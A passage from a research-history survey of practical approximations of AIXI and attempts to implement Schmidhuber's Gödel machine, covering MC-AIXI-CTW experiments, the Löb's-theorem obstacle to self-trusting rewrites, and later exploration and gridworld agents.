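Better simulations can also make up for having fewer of them. In a preliminary experiment on the Cheese Maze, the agent learned to predict its own choices and used these predictions instead of random actions in the later part of each simulation. With 100 simulations per decision, the agent scored about −1 per cycle on average when it used random actions, the same as if it wandered without hitting a wall or finding the cheese. When it used the learned predictions, its average score rose above zero, which means it found the cheese in fewer than 11 steps on average.

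### What the Pac-Man agent learned

Pac-Man was by far the largest problem, with more than 2<sup>50</sup> states. The agent lost a point for every move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 when a ghost caught it. It gained 10 for each piece of food and 100 for clearing the maze.

The Pac-Man agent received 16 bits of observation, which encoded whether there was a wall on each side, whether a ghost or food was in sight in each direction, whether food was within two, three or four steps, and whether Pac-Man was under the influence of a power pill. It did not see the screen or know the layout of the maze. These sensors are well chosen. For example, the range of the food detector matches the agent's four-cycle lookahead in the 2011 experiments.

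Veness and colleagues watched the agent play and judged that it had learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts. In the 2009 draft, it did so after 2.5 million cycles of random exploration. Its average reward kept rising with more experience and more search, but its play was visibly short of optimal, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts nearby. One would expect an agent that remembers and plans only a few cycles to struggle there, since nothing in its recent history or near future makes one direction better than the other.

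Chasing ghosts after eating a power pill was the main behavior the agent had not learned. This may be only weak evidence about its ability to learn, because the listed rewards include nothing for eating a ghost. A chase would help only indirectly, by making the maze safer for a while.

The Pac-Man experiment also indicates how far the method was from handling "real-world image or audio data", which Veness and colleagues considered out of reach. They warned that learning an environment that needs a large suffix tree would take "prohibitive amounts of experience". Even a black-and-white image of 32 × 32 pixels has 1,024 bits, more than ten times the longest context in their experiments.

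### A test on randomly generated programs

Nine hand-picked problems are a small sample, and the designers had adjusted the settings to each of them. A broader test came in the same year from Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Shane Legg and Hutter had earlier proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by its expected reward in every computable environment, giving simple environments more weight:

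$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and V is the agent's expected total reward. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. Nobody can compute the sum, so Legg and Veness estimated a similar quantity by generating random programs, using each as an environment, and averaging the agent's rewards. Short programs come up more often, so the average needs no explicit weights. They called this the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

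The programs were written in BF, a minimal language with eight instructions, to which Legg and Veness added one for random numbers. In each cycle, a program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward and an observation. Legg and Veness discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, and ran each of the others twice, the second time with all rewards reversed. An agent that acts at random therefore scores zero.

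Legg and Veness compared MC-AIXI-CTW with a random agent and four simple learners. One learner tracked only the average reward of each action, and the other three were versions of Q-learning, which estimates the value of actions without building a model of the environment. MC-AIXI-CTW scored highest in episodes of 100,000 cycles. In shorter episodes it lost this advantage, while the other agents ranked in the same order. They concluded that MC-AIXI-CTW's model is slow to learn but ultimately the most powerful, and reported that their first attempts to make the agent competitive in shorter episodes had failed.

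In some respects this is better evidence of generality than the 2011 article provides. The experimenters could not adjust the agent to each environment, because there were thousands and nobody had designed them. However, they were also trying to validate the test, and took it as a good sign that agents "expected to be more intelligent", including MC-AIXI-CTW, scored higher. The same ranking can't be strong evidence both that the test is sound and that the agent is good, particularly when one of the two experimenters had built the agent.

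The environments were also simpler than "all computable environments" suggests. Almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness thought programs with fewer than five symbols were not very interesting, though they found many of the 30-symbol programs incomprehensible. The results were similar when they made small changes to the language, but they did not try a different language. They called the choice of reference machine perhaps the most worrying problem with the measure.

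Legg and Veness also varied the agent's two main settings, in episodes of 50,000 cycles. More simulations per decision consistently raised the score. Lengthening the context beyond 8 bits did not seem to help, although the error margins were too wide to be sure. With five possible values each for actions, observations and rewards, 8 bits hold roughly one cycle. If the plateau is real, the agent got most of its score from reacting to what had just happened and little from learning from longer histories. They suggested that longer contexts might help in longer episodes.

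### Claims and doubts

In the abstract of their 2011 paper, Veness and colleagues write that it had been unclear whether AIXI could lead to practical algorithms, and they answer this "hitherto open question in the affirmative". That claim is modest, and a working agent is enough to support it. They compare AIXI's role to that of the minimax principle in decision theory, which defines what is optimal given unlimited computation and guides the design of algorithms but is not itself an algorithm.

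"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" concludes that its program is the first feasible general agent that "*directly* and *scalably*" approximates AIXI. The program does scale in that more experience and more search generally improved its scores, but it does not keep getting closer to AIXI as they increase.

As with OOPS, the wording changed between versions. The 2009 draft claimed "state-of-the-art performance in both generality" and optimality, but its abstract also called the tests "toy problem domains". The published abstract contains neither phrase and reports "a set of encouraging results".

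Hutter was much more enthusiastic in his 2012 overview. He praised the program's "impressive performance" and called it a "practical breakthrough" that was "finally muting earlier critique" that his work was only theoretical. He wrote that, for the first time, the same agent could adapt to diverse environments "without any domain knowledge".

Nobody gave the agent the rules of any game, but for each game the designers chose how far it looked ahead, how much it remembered and how long it explored. For Pac-Man, they also designed its observations. It was not the first agent to adapt in this way. In the 2011 comparison, U-Tree, which was then 15 years old, learned most of the same problems, also without the rules and with settings for each problem.

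Hutter also wrote that "AIXI" had learned to play Pac-Man, although the agent that played was MC-AIXI-CTW. The difference matters because elsewhere in the overview he uses AIXI's optimality to argue that it solves the AI problem in theory. A different agent's mediocre play at Pac-Man neither supports nor weakens that argument.

He thought it "seems feasible" for some variant of the program to learn all of the hundreds of other 1980s arcade games by trial and error. This is hard to reconcile with the warning about images in the article he had co-written, unless someone designed a compact set of sensors for every game. He did say that the results were only the beginning and that extensions would need long-term memory and better planning heuristics.

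Reactions elsewhere were mixed. A commenter on one online forum doubted that an algorithm could be specialised for Pac-Man and remain general, and expected it to become a starting point for narrow applications. The separate settings partly support this doubt, although the learning and planning code stayed the same. In discussions of AI safety, people cited the Pac-Man result alongside experts' doubts that approximating AIXI was a promising route to human-level AI. Some of them valued AIXI because its exact definition made it possible to prove things about how such an agent would behave, regardless of the program's scores. Hutter noted that practical versions of the intelligence tests, including AIQ, had also received "quite some media attention".

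### Citations and public code

By June 2026, Scopus listed 119 citations of the article by Veness and colleagues, or about eight a year. Its code has stayed in use longer than that of most projects in this area. Veness and colleagues released their implementations of all three algorithms, so others could check the comparison as well as the agent. *MC-AIXI-CTW*, by Hutter and Visentin, provided a simpler C++ version with a tutorial and several of the games. Other programmers copied this version and translated it into Python.

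The program is small enough for a student exercise. In 2019, a group at the Australian National University completed a skeleton version supplied by their instructor and tested it on a range of games, as they describe in *mc aixi ctw*. Four of the original six students finished.

A more recent version, written in Rust, runs in a web browser. *Even better Open-source AIT Software* (Noah, 2026) reports that it was 70 to 140 times faster than the Python version and 1.4 to 3 times faster than the C++ version in equivalent tests. In 18 trials, it earned more reward than both older programs in 5, less than both in 6, and an amount in between in 7. Three equally good programs would produce about six of each on average, so the speedup does not appear to have changed how well the agent plays.

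## Attempts to build a Gödel machine, 2003–2015

Work on AIXI produced agents that anyone could test on games. A comparable result for the Gödel machine would be a program that proves that one change to its own code, even a very small one, is useful and then makes it. None of the projects described below reported such a program. Together, they produced an interpreter that lets a running program inspect and edit itself, and a method for a theorem prover to show that certain statements are true if they have a proof.

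### What a first rewrite would require

Suppose a machine's solver often needs the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and adds them one at a time. The formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same answer in three operations. A Gödel machine that replaced the loop with the formula would be a convincing demonstration, and the mathematics is a textbook exercise. But most of the proof would be about the machine, so its designers would first have to build four things:

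- A formal model of the running machine. The proof has to establish that certain memory cells will still contain the loop when the switch happens, and that the new code will take less time.
- A utility function in the same logic. The proof has to show that faster sums lead to more reward, and that the gain exceeds the cost of switching.
- A proof searcher that can reason about code that includes itself. The value of not switching depends on what the searcher would go on to find.
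- A safe switch, which makes the change at the time assumed in the proof and leaves a working program behind.

Schmidhuber's original papers describe all four, but mostly in outline. Bas Steunebrink, a postdoctoral researcher in his group in Switzerland, then began to build the machine with him.

### A new target theorem

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011), in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, revised the design to make it easier to program. The original utility function adds up rewards over future time steps, which they found tricky to implement. The original target theorem refers to a switchbit without specifying which code runs when the bit is 1.

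They solved both problems with continuations. A continuation is an explicit record of what a program still has to do, whereas the more familiar call stack records how the program got to its present point. When the next instruction has only one possible result, their utility function is

$$u_{\bar s}(s,c)=\mathbb{E}[\,r_{\bar s}(s)\,]+u_{\bar s}(s',c')$$

Here s is the state under evaluation and c is its continuation, while s′ and c′ are the state and continuation one instruction later. The utility function u and the reward function r must come from s̄, the machine's present state. If the machine instead judged a rewrite by the utility function the rewrite would install, it could approve one that simply gave itself the highest possible score.

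The model of the environment, by contrast, comes from s, because the machine has to update it as it learns. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber do not discuss whether a rewrite could therefore look useful merely because it installs a more favorable model.

The new target theorem compares two continuations:

$$u_{\bar s}(s,\{\text{wait until } t;\ switchprog\})\;>\;u_{\bar s}(s,\{scheduler\})$$

On the left, the machine waits until time t and then runs the rewrite. On the right, it keeps running its scheduler, which alternates between the solver and the searcher. The machine waits because finding a proof takes time, and its state changes in the meantime.

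The 2011 paper gives two ways to look for such a theorem. The searcher can derive theorems from the axioms until one has the right form. Or it can start with a candidate rewrite, such as an optimization that compilers already use, and run both continuations on a copy of the machine until it has settled the inequality or time t has passed. These two methods and their combinations are the "family" in the title, and they are possible implementations rather than working programs.

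The second method resembles an ordinary test, but the right-hand side covers everything the machine would do for the rest of its life if it did not switch. No simulation can finish all of that before time t, so the searcher would still need a general argument.

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber also claimed that adding a proof searcher to an existing solver, or "gödelizing" it, is always harmless. They argued that before the first rewrite, the searcher does little except use a fixed share of the processing time, say half, and that a computer twice as fast makes up for this. But the original solver would also run twice as fast on that computer, so until the machine finds a rewrite, the gödelized solver would run at half the original's speed on any hardware.

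### An interpreter on one floor

Their next publication, *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*, is a chapter in Wang and Goertzel's *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). The chapter is about how a running program can access its own workings.

An interpreter is a program that runs other programs, usually without giving them access to its internal records. In the 1980s, computer scientists designed reflective interpreters, which let a program read and change these records. If the program can also change the interpreter, a second interpreter has to run the first, a third has to run the second, and so on, forming an infinite "reflective tower". Nesting two interpreters that share memory gives a usable but slow approximation.

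Steunebrink and Schmidhuber instead proposed a "reflective bungalow" with a single interpreter. It stores programs, the values of variables and continuations all as linked pairs, so a program that can read and change pairs can also read and change its own code and next steps. The function swap-continuation exchanges the steps the program was about to take for a different list. The core of the language has only 21 built-in functions, and an error produces a special value instead of stopping the program. A language this small is relatively easy to describe in the axioms that the proof searcher would need.

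Each step of the interpreter took about 20 nanoseconds on an average PC from 2009. The program can interrupt itself between any two steps, so it has about 50 million chances per second to inspect itself. This figure measures how precisely the machine can time an inspection, not how quickly it could find a proof.

The built-in functions are fixed, so a program cannot speed up its own interpreter. According to the 2012 chapter, "The regress in self-modifiability has to end somewhere." This restriction is compatible with the theory if the designer treats the interpreter as part of the hardware, which the axioms have to describe anyway.

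### Sleight and the state of the project in 2013

Steunebrink turned these ideas into a system called Sleight, which translates programs written in Scheme and runs them on a virtual machine. He described it in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, an October 2013 interview with Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit.

In the infinite tower, a program moves up one floor to inspect the interpreter that is running it. Sleight imitates this with a single stack of saved interpreter states. It moves up a floor by taking a state off the stack and continuing from there, and moves down by putting the current state on the stack. Two languages of the 1980s, Brown and Blond, had already used such a stack. Steunebrink added the ability to interrupt a program at any step and to run several processes side by side, as a Gödel machine must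 do with its solver and searcher. A process could cripple itself, but it could not crash the virtual machine.

Steunebrink said that the technical problem of letting a system inspect itself at any time "can be considered solved", but that the full Gödel machine was still "ongoing work". He was encoding the system's rules of operation in a program that the system could run. So two years after the paper on "implementations", he was still working on the formal model of the machine, the first of the four parts.

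Steunebrink and Schmidhuber report no task, proof or rewrite in either publication, and Steunebrink mentioned none in the interview. Sleight let a program change itself, but nothing in these accounts shows that a program ever did so because it had proved the change useful.

The proof searcher was the least certain part. Steunebrink wondered how well existing theorem provers would handle code that is running, has limited time and memory, and contains the theorem prover itself. Such tools are usually designed to reason about something that doesn't change during the proof. A machine could reason about a frozen copy of itself, but it would then have to prove that its conclusions still held for the live version at the time of the switch.

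He told Muehlhauser that he was hedging his bets by also working on AERA, a different kind of self-improving system. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), by Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues including Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, presents a design that starts from a small seed and improves by modeling itself and its environment as it gains experience.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Steunebrink also mentioned a possible theoretical hurdle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had written about that year. It arises when a machine considers a successor that will keep rewriting itself and that uses the same logical system, T, for its proofs as the machine does.

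1. The successor will make further rewrites whenever it finds a proof in T that they are useful. The present machine cannot list these rewrites in advance.
2. To show that the successor will do well, the present machine therefore needs a general argument: every rewrite the successor makes will have a proof in T, so every rewrite will be useful.
3. This argument assumes that whatever T proves about usefulness is true, and the present machine has to prove that assumption in T.
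4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only for statements S that T already proves.
5. T therefore cannot vouch for its own future proofs in general. It can do so only one statement at a time, after it has proved the statement anyway.

The statement 0 = 1 is the simplest example. Proving "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to proving that T never proves 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that includes enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

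A stronger logic can be used to verify a weaker one. But if each machine can only approve successors that use a weaker logic than its own, the logic gets weaker with every rewrite, and eventually none of its original strength is left.

The global optimality theorem still holds despite this obstacle, because it covers only the rewrites that the machine has proved useful. Löb's theorem limits how many such proofs there are. In Serious Science's popular lecture *Gödel Machine*, Schmidhuber considers the worry that a useful first change might lead to destructive later ones. He answers that a proof for the first change already takes into account all the later changes it leads to. This is correct, but it also makes the proof very hard to find, because the machine has to establish beforehand that changes it cannot yet describe will do no harm.

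A rewrite avoids the problem if the successor is a fixed program without a proof searcher, because the machine then only has to analyze what that program does. The obstacle is most serious for a faster proof searcher, the kind of improvement for which Schmidhuber had made the searcher rewritable. A faster searcher is valuable because it finds useful rewrites sooner. The natural way to prove its value is to assume that rewrites with a proof are useful, but T cannot prove this assumption.

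### Reflection in a theorem prover

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) worked on this problem using HOL4, one of several existing theorem provers that check mathematical proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). Fallenstein was at MIRI and Kumar at the University of Cambridge.

Fallenstein and Kumar used two copies of the logic. Outer HOL is the logic in which HOL4 works, and inner HOL is a formal description of the same logic inside outer HOL. Kumar and other colleagues had already shown that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. A model is a way of giving meanings to the symbols so that all the axioms hold. To get from truth in a model to truth in outer HOL, Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that takes a statement S and builds a model in which the inner version of S means the same as the outer one. The result is a theorem of the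 form "if inner HOL proves S, then S".

This does not violate Löb's theorem, because a stronger system is again used to justify a weaker one. Outer HOL assumes that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, and the inner proof may not use that assumption. Such a cardinal is an infinite size so large that ordinary set theory, if consistent, cannot prove that it exists.

This is enough for a single kind of update. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. If every version has to keep the same replacement mechanism and proof checker, the designers need to establish only once that the conclusions of proofs the checker accepts are true. The difficulty returns when a new version may also change the replacement mechanism.

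For this case they used a technique called model polymorphism. Let A(t) be the assumption that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates. Each version may install a new version w only if it has a proof that

$$\text{for every } t,\quad A(t)\Rightarrow Safe(t,w)$$

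Fallenstein and Kumar's program shows that if inner HOL proves this statement, then in outer HOL A(t + 1) implies Safe(t, w) for every t. The assumption is now one step stronger, but so is the conclusion about the version that installed w. If w is safe for t updates, the installing version is safe for t + 1, because the installation counts as an update. The installing version therefore satisfies the same condition that it imposes on w, provided that somebody has also verified how it behaves before any update. This lets each version approve the next without a fixed limit on the number of generations.

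However, the designers must accept A(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that if an even larger infinite size, called a Mahlo cardinal, exists, then all these assumptions hold in a suitable model. Set theorists use such assumptions, but nobody can prove them from the ordinary axioms.

The code that produces these theorems is about 1,800 lines long, with another 1,000 lines of supporting proofs. In MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Fallenstein explains that theory alone might have misled researchers about where the engineering difficulties lie. The main unexpected difficulty came from HOL's polymorphism, which allows one definition to apply to many types. The program has to match inner and outer meanings separately for each type that a statement uses.

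The operating system remained an unimplemented example. Fallenstein and Kumar left a self-modifying system to future work, and MIRI announced that it next aimed to develop toy agents inside the theorem prover. An outside reviewer noted that nobody had yet tried a self-updating program, and that HOL seemed to lack a runnable checker for the inner proofs. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed with this overview and reported that the follow-on project was going slowly because HOL itself needed further development.

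Their condition is also weaker than a Gödel machine's, because an update has to be safe but need not be better than the present version or than continuing to search.

An older theorem prover, Milawa, came closer to a rewrite justified by proof. It can replace its entire proof checker when it receives a proof that the new checker accepts only statements the old one could also have proved. But it does not search for improvements by itself, and it has no utility function to judge whether a new checker is worth having.

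### How much the obstacle matters

In 2016, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had experts review several of MIRI's results. They singled out Fallenstein and Kumar's paper as technically impressive work that relatively few computer scientists could have done. But Open Philanthropy's advisers thought MIRI's theoretical research was unlikely to be very useful, especially if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

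Two of the advisers who reviewed the paper doubted that Löb's theorem would cause serious trouble for practical AI systems. One reasoned that a system could judge its own reliability without proofs, from the same kinds of evidence that people use. The other expected agents to rely mainly on heuristics. Soares agreed that practical systems would almost certainly not be based on logic, and denied that the goal was to build AI out of theorem provers. But he argued that if heuristics approximate a method that fails when applied to itself, they will probably not work well either.

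One reviewer suggested the simpler solution of giving an agent enough extra axioms to trust its successors for a fixed number of generations. Soares replied that this helps "in a sense" but leaves the underlying problem unsolved. A fixed number, such as ten, would still be plenty for a toy Gödel machine, since Steunebrink and Schmidhuber reported none that had justified even one rewrite. Löb's theorem seriously limits unlimited self-improvement, but it does not explain why nobody had demonstrated a single justified rewrite.

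### The burden on the proof searcher

A simpler explanation is that a Gödel machine relies on its proof searcher for nearly all of self-improvement, both finding good changes to the program and recognizing them.

Searching for proof techniques in order of probability does not make these tasks manageable. Suppose a useful technique is only 20 instructions long, and all 21 built-in functions of Steunebrink and Schmidhuber's language are equally likely at each position. The technique's probability is then about 4 × 10<sup>−27</sup>. At 50 million steps per second, the search would take more than 100 billion years, even if the technique needed just one step. A designer could supply a modern theorem prover and a library of lemmas about the machine, which would help enormously. But as with the recursion instructions in OOPS, much of the success would then be due to the designer.

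Schmidhuber replies that humans cannot do much without a proof either, but his reply concerns rewrites that are unprovable in principle. It does not address rewrites that programmers would simply test because a proof exists but nobody can find it in time.

In the lecture, he also addresses the objection that formal proofs are of little use in an uncertain world. He says the designer can include axioms for probability, and the machine can then prove theorems about expected reward, as machine learning researchers routinely do. This is true, but those researchers usually start from a precisely defined mathematical setting. A designer would have to write axioms that describe the machine's real environment well enough to show that a particular piece of code will earn more reward in it.

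### How readers took the word "implementations"

In the abstract of the 2011 paper, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber refer to experience with "a virtual machine capable of running the first Gödel Machine implementation", which could easily lead a reader to conclude that the implementation existed. Further on, they describe an "ongoing effort to build a full Gödel Machine". The words "Towards an Actual" in the title of the 2012 chapter make it much clearer that the implementation was unfinished.

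The technology blog StorageMojo quoted the first sentence of the 2011 abstract and said that Gödel machines were "now a standard part of the AI toolset". The blogger wondered what hardware the Gödel machine ran on and how heavily it used storage, and assumed it could run on a massively parallel system like IBM's Watson. None of the commenters asked whether anyone had ever run one. One disputed the blog's summary of Gödel's theorem. Another, who was writing a book about AI and had interviewed Schmidhuber, had "no doubt" that the Gödel machine would advance the field.

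A third commenter compared the idea to advanced compilers, which have to produce fast code for many kinds of processor. He wrote that performance depends on so many hardware details that the best strategy is to try many versions and keep the fastest. This is self-improvement by testing instead of proof, and the later systems named after the Gödel machine work similarly.

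## Approximations of AIXI since 2012

Unlike the Gödel machine, AIXI already had a working approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, that other researchers could improve. Its suffix trees captured only patterns over short stretches of history, and it had to run a new search before every move. Later researchers replaced the trees, the search or both. Some of their agents kept so little of AIXI that the results are mainly evidence for other methods.

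### Choosing one model instead of averaging

Hutter introduced feature reinforcement learning in 2009, and Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2014), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, review its first five years. An agent's full history never occurs twice, so the agent can't look up what worked the last time it was in the same position. Feature reinforcement learning searches for a function φ that reduces every history to one of a limited number of states, such as the last two observations. Standard methods can then learn the best action in each state. The original version looks for the φ that minimizes

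$$CL(s_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})+CL(r_{1:n}\mid s_{1:n},a_{1:n})+CL(\phi)$$

where s stands for the states and CL is a code length, the number of bits an efficient code needs to record something. If φ produces too few states, the rewards look random and take many bits to record. If it produces too many, recording the states takes too many bits.

Like AIXI, the formula favors short descriptions. But the agent uses only the best φ it has found by random search, whereas AIXI averages over all its models. This lets the agent work out a policy once and then follow it without searching before every move.

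Daswani and colleagues report that a 2011 version based on context trees did about as well as the best MC-AIXI-CTW agent on small problems such as Tiger and the Cheese Maze. A 2012 version could compete on Pac-Man, but it needed so much memory that it had to discard its trees at the start of every learning round and rebuild them from recent experience. Another version allowed the trees to loop back. This helps in a T-maze, where a signal at the start of a corridor indicates which way to turn at the end, because a looping tree can skip the steps in between that an ordinary suffix tree has to branch on. A 2013 version, which chose features by how well they predicted future reward, beat MC-AIXI-CTW on Pac-Man.

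By 2014 these tests had become too easy to show differences between the better algorithms, and the researchers were turning to Atari video games. Their first attempt, still in progress, was an agent that learned by imitating a tree search that used the game emulator to look ahead. The emulator is a perfect model of the game, whereas AIXI is supposed to learn its model for itself.

### Context trees on Atari games

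In 2014 Bellemare, Veness and Talvitie adapted a successor of context tree weighting to model the screens of Atari games. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) then used a simplified version of this model to help agents explore.

Exploration is especially hard in Montezuma's Revenge. To leave the first room, the player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open a door. Random moves almost never do this, so most earlier agents scored close to zero. One remedy is to give the agent extra reward for reaching situations it has rarely seen. But exact screens seldom repeat, so a simple count of past visits is nearly always zero.

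Bellemare and colleagues derived a more useful count from a density model, which estimates the probability of each screen from the screens seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model learns from it, and ρ′ its probability immediately afterwards. If the model simply counted, with N visits to this screen among n in total, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these two equations for N gives the pseudo-count

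$$\hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If seeing a screen once more raises the model's probability for it from 2% to 3%, the model is still learning a lot from that screen, and the pseudo-count is about 2. If the probability rises only to 2.1%, the pseudo-count is about 20. The model also generalizes, so a screen that resembles familiar ones gets a higher count than a completely new one. The agent's bonus was 0.05 divided by the square root of the pseudo-count plus a small constant, which prevents division by zero.

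The density model shrank each screen to 42 × 42 pixels in eight shades of gray. A separate context-tree model predicted each pixel from up to four of its neighbors. Double DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, chose the moves.

After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and the agent without it had visited two. With the bonus, the average score was 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames, higher than any previously published result. These results also depended on a change Bellemare and colleagues had made to Double DQN, which let it learn partly from the total rewards that actually followed each move. Without this change, an agent with the bonus still explored more than an agent without it, but its performance soon deteriorated.

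They also added the bonus to another learning method, A3C, and tested it on 60 games. With the bonus, the agent failed to do clearly better than random play in 10 games, down from 15. The bonus helped with hard exploration problems but was not a general improvement. Plain A3C had the best average score in 26 games, the version with the bonus in 24, and DQN in most of the rest.

The context trees in this work come mainly from data compression, where context tree weighting was in use before AIXI existed. The comparison of a screen's probability before and after learning also draws on compression research. The density model ignores the agent's actions and the order of the screens, so it cannot predict what an action will do. The agent does not plan with it, and no theorem about AIXI applies.

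*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) replaced the context trees with a neural network to study whether a better density model leads to better exploration. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) describes context trees and a neural network called PixelCNN as two density models for the same kind of exploration bonus.

A looser connection to AIXI is information gain, which measures how much an observation changes the weights in a Bayesian mixture. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the information gain from a screen is at most one divided by its pseudo-count. Some theoretical relatives of AIXI aim only to maximize information gain, and in 2017 researchers ran several of these agents for the first time.

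### Bayesian agents in small gridworlds

*AIXIjs* (2017) is a thesis with accompanying JavaScript software that lets visitors watch AIXI-like agents in a web browser. It was meant to introduce newcomers to the field and provide a reference implementation. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) surveys the agents and reports the main experiments, which it describes as the only non-trivial ones relating to AIXI apart from MC-AIXI-CTW.

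Most experiments used a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and sees only which of the four adjacent tiles are walls. It loses 1 point for stepping on an empty tile and 10 for hitting a wall. One tile holds a dispenser, which looks like an empty tile but gives 100 points with probability 0.75 in every cycle the agent spends there. The best strategy is to find the dispenser and stay there.

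The simpler of the two model classes contains 100 environments, one for each possible position of the dispenser. The agent starts with a correct model of the maze, the rules and the payout probability. When it visits a tile and gets no payout, the weight of that tile's environment falls to a quarter of its previous value relative to the weights of the environments for unvisited tiles. The first payout identifies the true environment.

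Learning is therefore very easy. If the true environment has a prior weight of 1/100, the general bound for Bayesian mixtures limits the agent's total expected squared prediction error to ln 100, or about 4.6, over its whole life. AIXI's theorem gives a similar guarantee for every computable environment, even if the designer has not listed it in advance. An experiment with 100 listed environments cannot test this broader guarantee.

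Even slightly richer classes are too large to list explicitly. A 6 × 6 grid in which every tile is either empty or a wall has 2<sup>36</sup> possible layouts, about 70 billion. The second model class avoids the list by keeping separate beliefs about each tile, so the agent can also learn the layout of the maze and the payout probabilities. The Bayesian agent AIξ, which is AIXI with a smaller model class, scored significantly higher with this class than with the first. It began with less information, so it explored more and got stuck less often. In a 20 × 20 maze, however, it settled for a poor dispenser and never found a better one.

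These demonstrations are more useful for showing how an agent behaves than for testing whether it is optimal. For example, theorists had predicted that an agent that seeks surprising observations could become fixated on a source of random noise, because noise is always surprising. An agent that seeks information gain should lose interest once it can learn nothing more from the noise. In the simple model class, the only source of noise is the dispenser, which gives rewards at random, and the surprise-seeking agents stayed there once they found it. The information-seeking agent moved on and explored slightly more of the maze. With the richer class its advantage was much larger, and in one run it had discovered over 90% of the maze by cycle 440.

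A theorem about the long run can be a poor guide to results in a short experiment, as a comparison with Thompson sampling shows. Thompson sampling picks one environment at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then picks again. It did worse than AIξ in the gridworld, even though its average shortfall from optimal play provably shrinks to zero and AIξ has no such guarantee.

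Aslanides and colleagues give two reasons. First, the agent goes to the tile where it guesses the dispenser is and waits there, which is a slow way to search. Second, it plans only six steps ahead, so if it picks an environment in which the dispenser is farther away, it has no reason to move toward it. AIξ considers all the possible positions together, so there is usually an unvisited tile nearby worth trying.

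The result is consistent with the theorem, which requires the agent to plan over nearly all of its discounted future reward. In these experiments a reward counted 1% less for every cycle of delay, so six cycles cover only about 6% of the total weight of future rewards. Covering 95% would take about 300 cycles. When both agents had the same computing time per move and a ten-cycle horizon, Thompson sampling came closer to AIξ, because simulating one environment takes less computation than simulating a mixture.

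Another result depended directly on the prior. An agent that always acts on the simplest environment it has not yet ruled out clearly beat AIξ in a maze where the dispenser always gave a reward. But the 100 environments differ only in the dispenser's position, so none is simpler than another in any useful sense. Aslanides and colleagues ranked them by the dispenser's tile number, counting row by row from the agent's starting corner. The "simplest" environments were therefore those with the dispenser close to the start, and the agent checked nearby tiles thoroughly before going deeper. This is a sensible way to search a maze, but it resulted from the numbering and is not evidence that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

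### Epidemic control with logical features

*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) addresses a much larger problem. Its agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, keeps MC-AIXI-CTW's tree search but changes the context trees. Each branch used to depend on a single recent bit, but it can now depend on any predicate, which is a yes-or-no question about the history that the designers can write in a formal logic, such as whether the agent has often used a certain action in the last few cycles.

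The main test was a simulated epidemic on a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 links, taken from email data. Each person is susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered and has one of three levels of immunity, which makes 12 possible conditions per person. The number of possible network states has 1,223 digits. The agent receives only test results, which are sometimes wrong or missing. At each step it can do nothing, vaccinate one of five groups, or quarantine the best-connected 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of people. It is penalized for these measures and for every positive test, and it earns a large reward for ending the epidemic.

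The designers generated 1,489 predicates, mostly about infection rates in parts of the network and the agent's own recent actions. There are about 10<sup>448</sup> possible subsets of these, so the agent first needs a smaller set. Its selection method works in several steps:

1. Take many small random samples of predicates, eight at a time in the main experiments.
2. For each possible reward, use past data to find the situations in which that reward is unusually likely.
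3. Drop every predicate in the sample that makes no difference to this classification.
4. Keep the predicates that survive in most of the samples that include them.

The context trees then learn to predict the next state and reward from the remaining predicates.

The agent learned plausible policies. When vaccines were weak, it quarantined people at almost every step and ended the epidemic quickly. When they were stronger, it mostly vaccinated and occasionally quarantined. Two older methods given the same predicates, including the U-Tree algorithm that Veness and colleagues had used for comparison, did not improve. On four simpler problems, the new agent did at least as well as both.

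The agent's performance depended heavily on how its predicates were selected. When Yang-Zhao and colleagues replaced their selection method with a standard one, a random forest, the same agent failed to improve and its average reward fell. The comparison with the older methods therefore doesn't show whether the Bayesian mixture helped. Giving U-Tree the small set of predicates that the new method selected would help test this. A comparison with a fixed rule, such as imposing a quarantine at every step, would also have been informative, since the agent's policy with weak vaccines was close to that.

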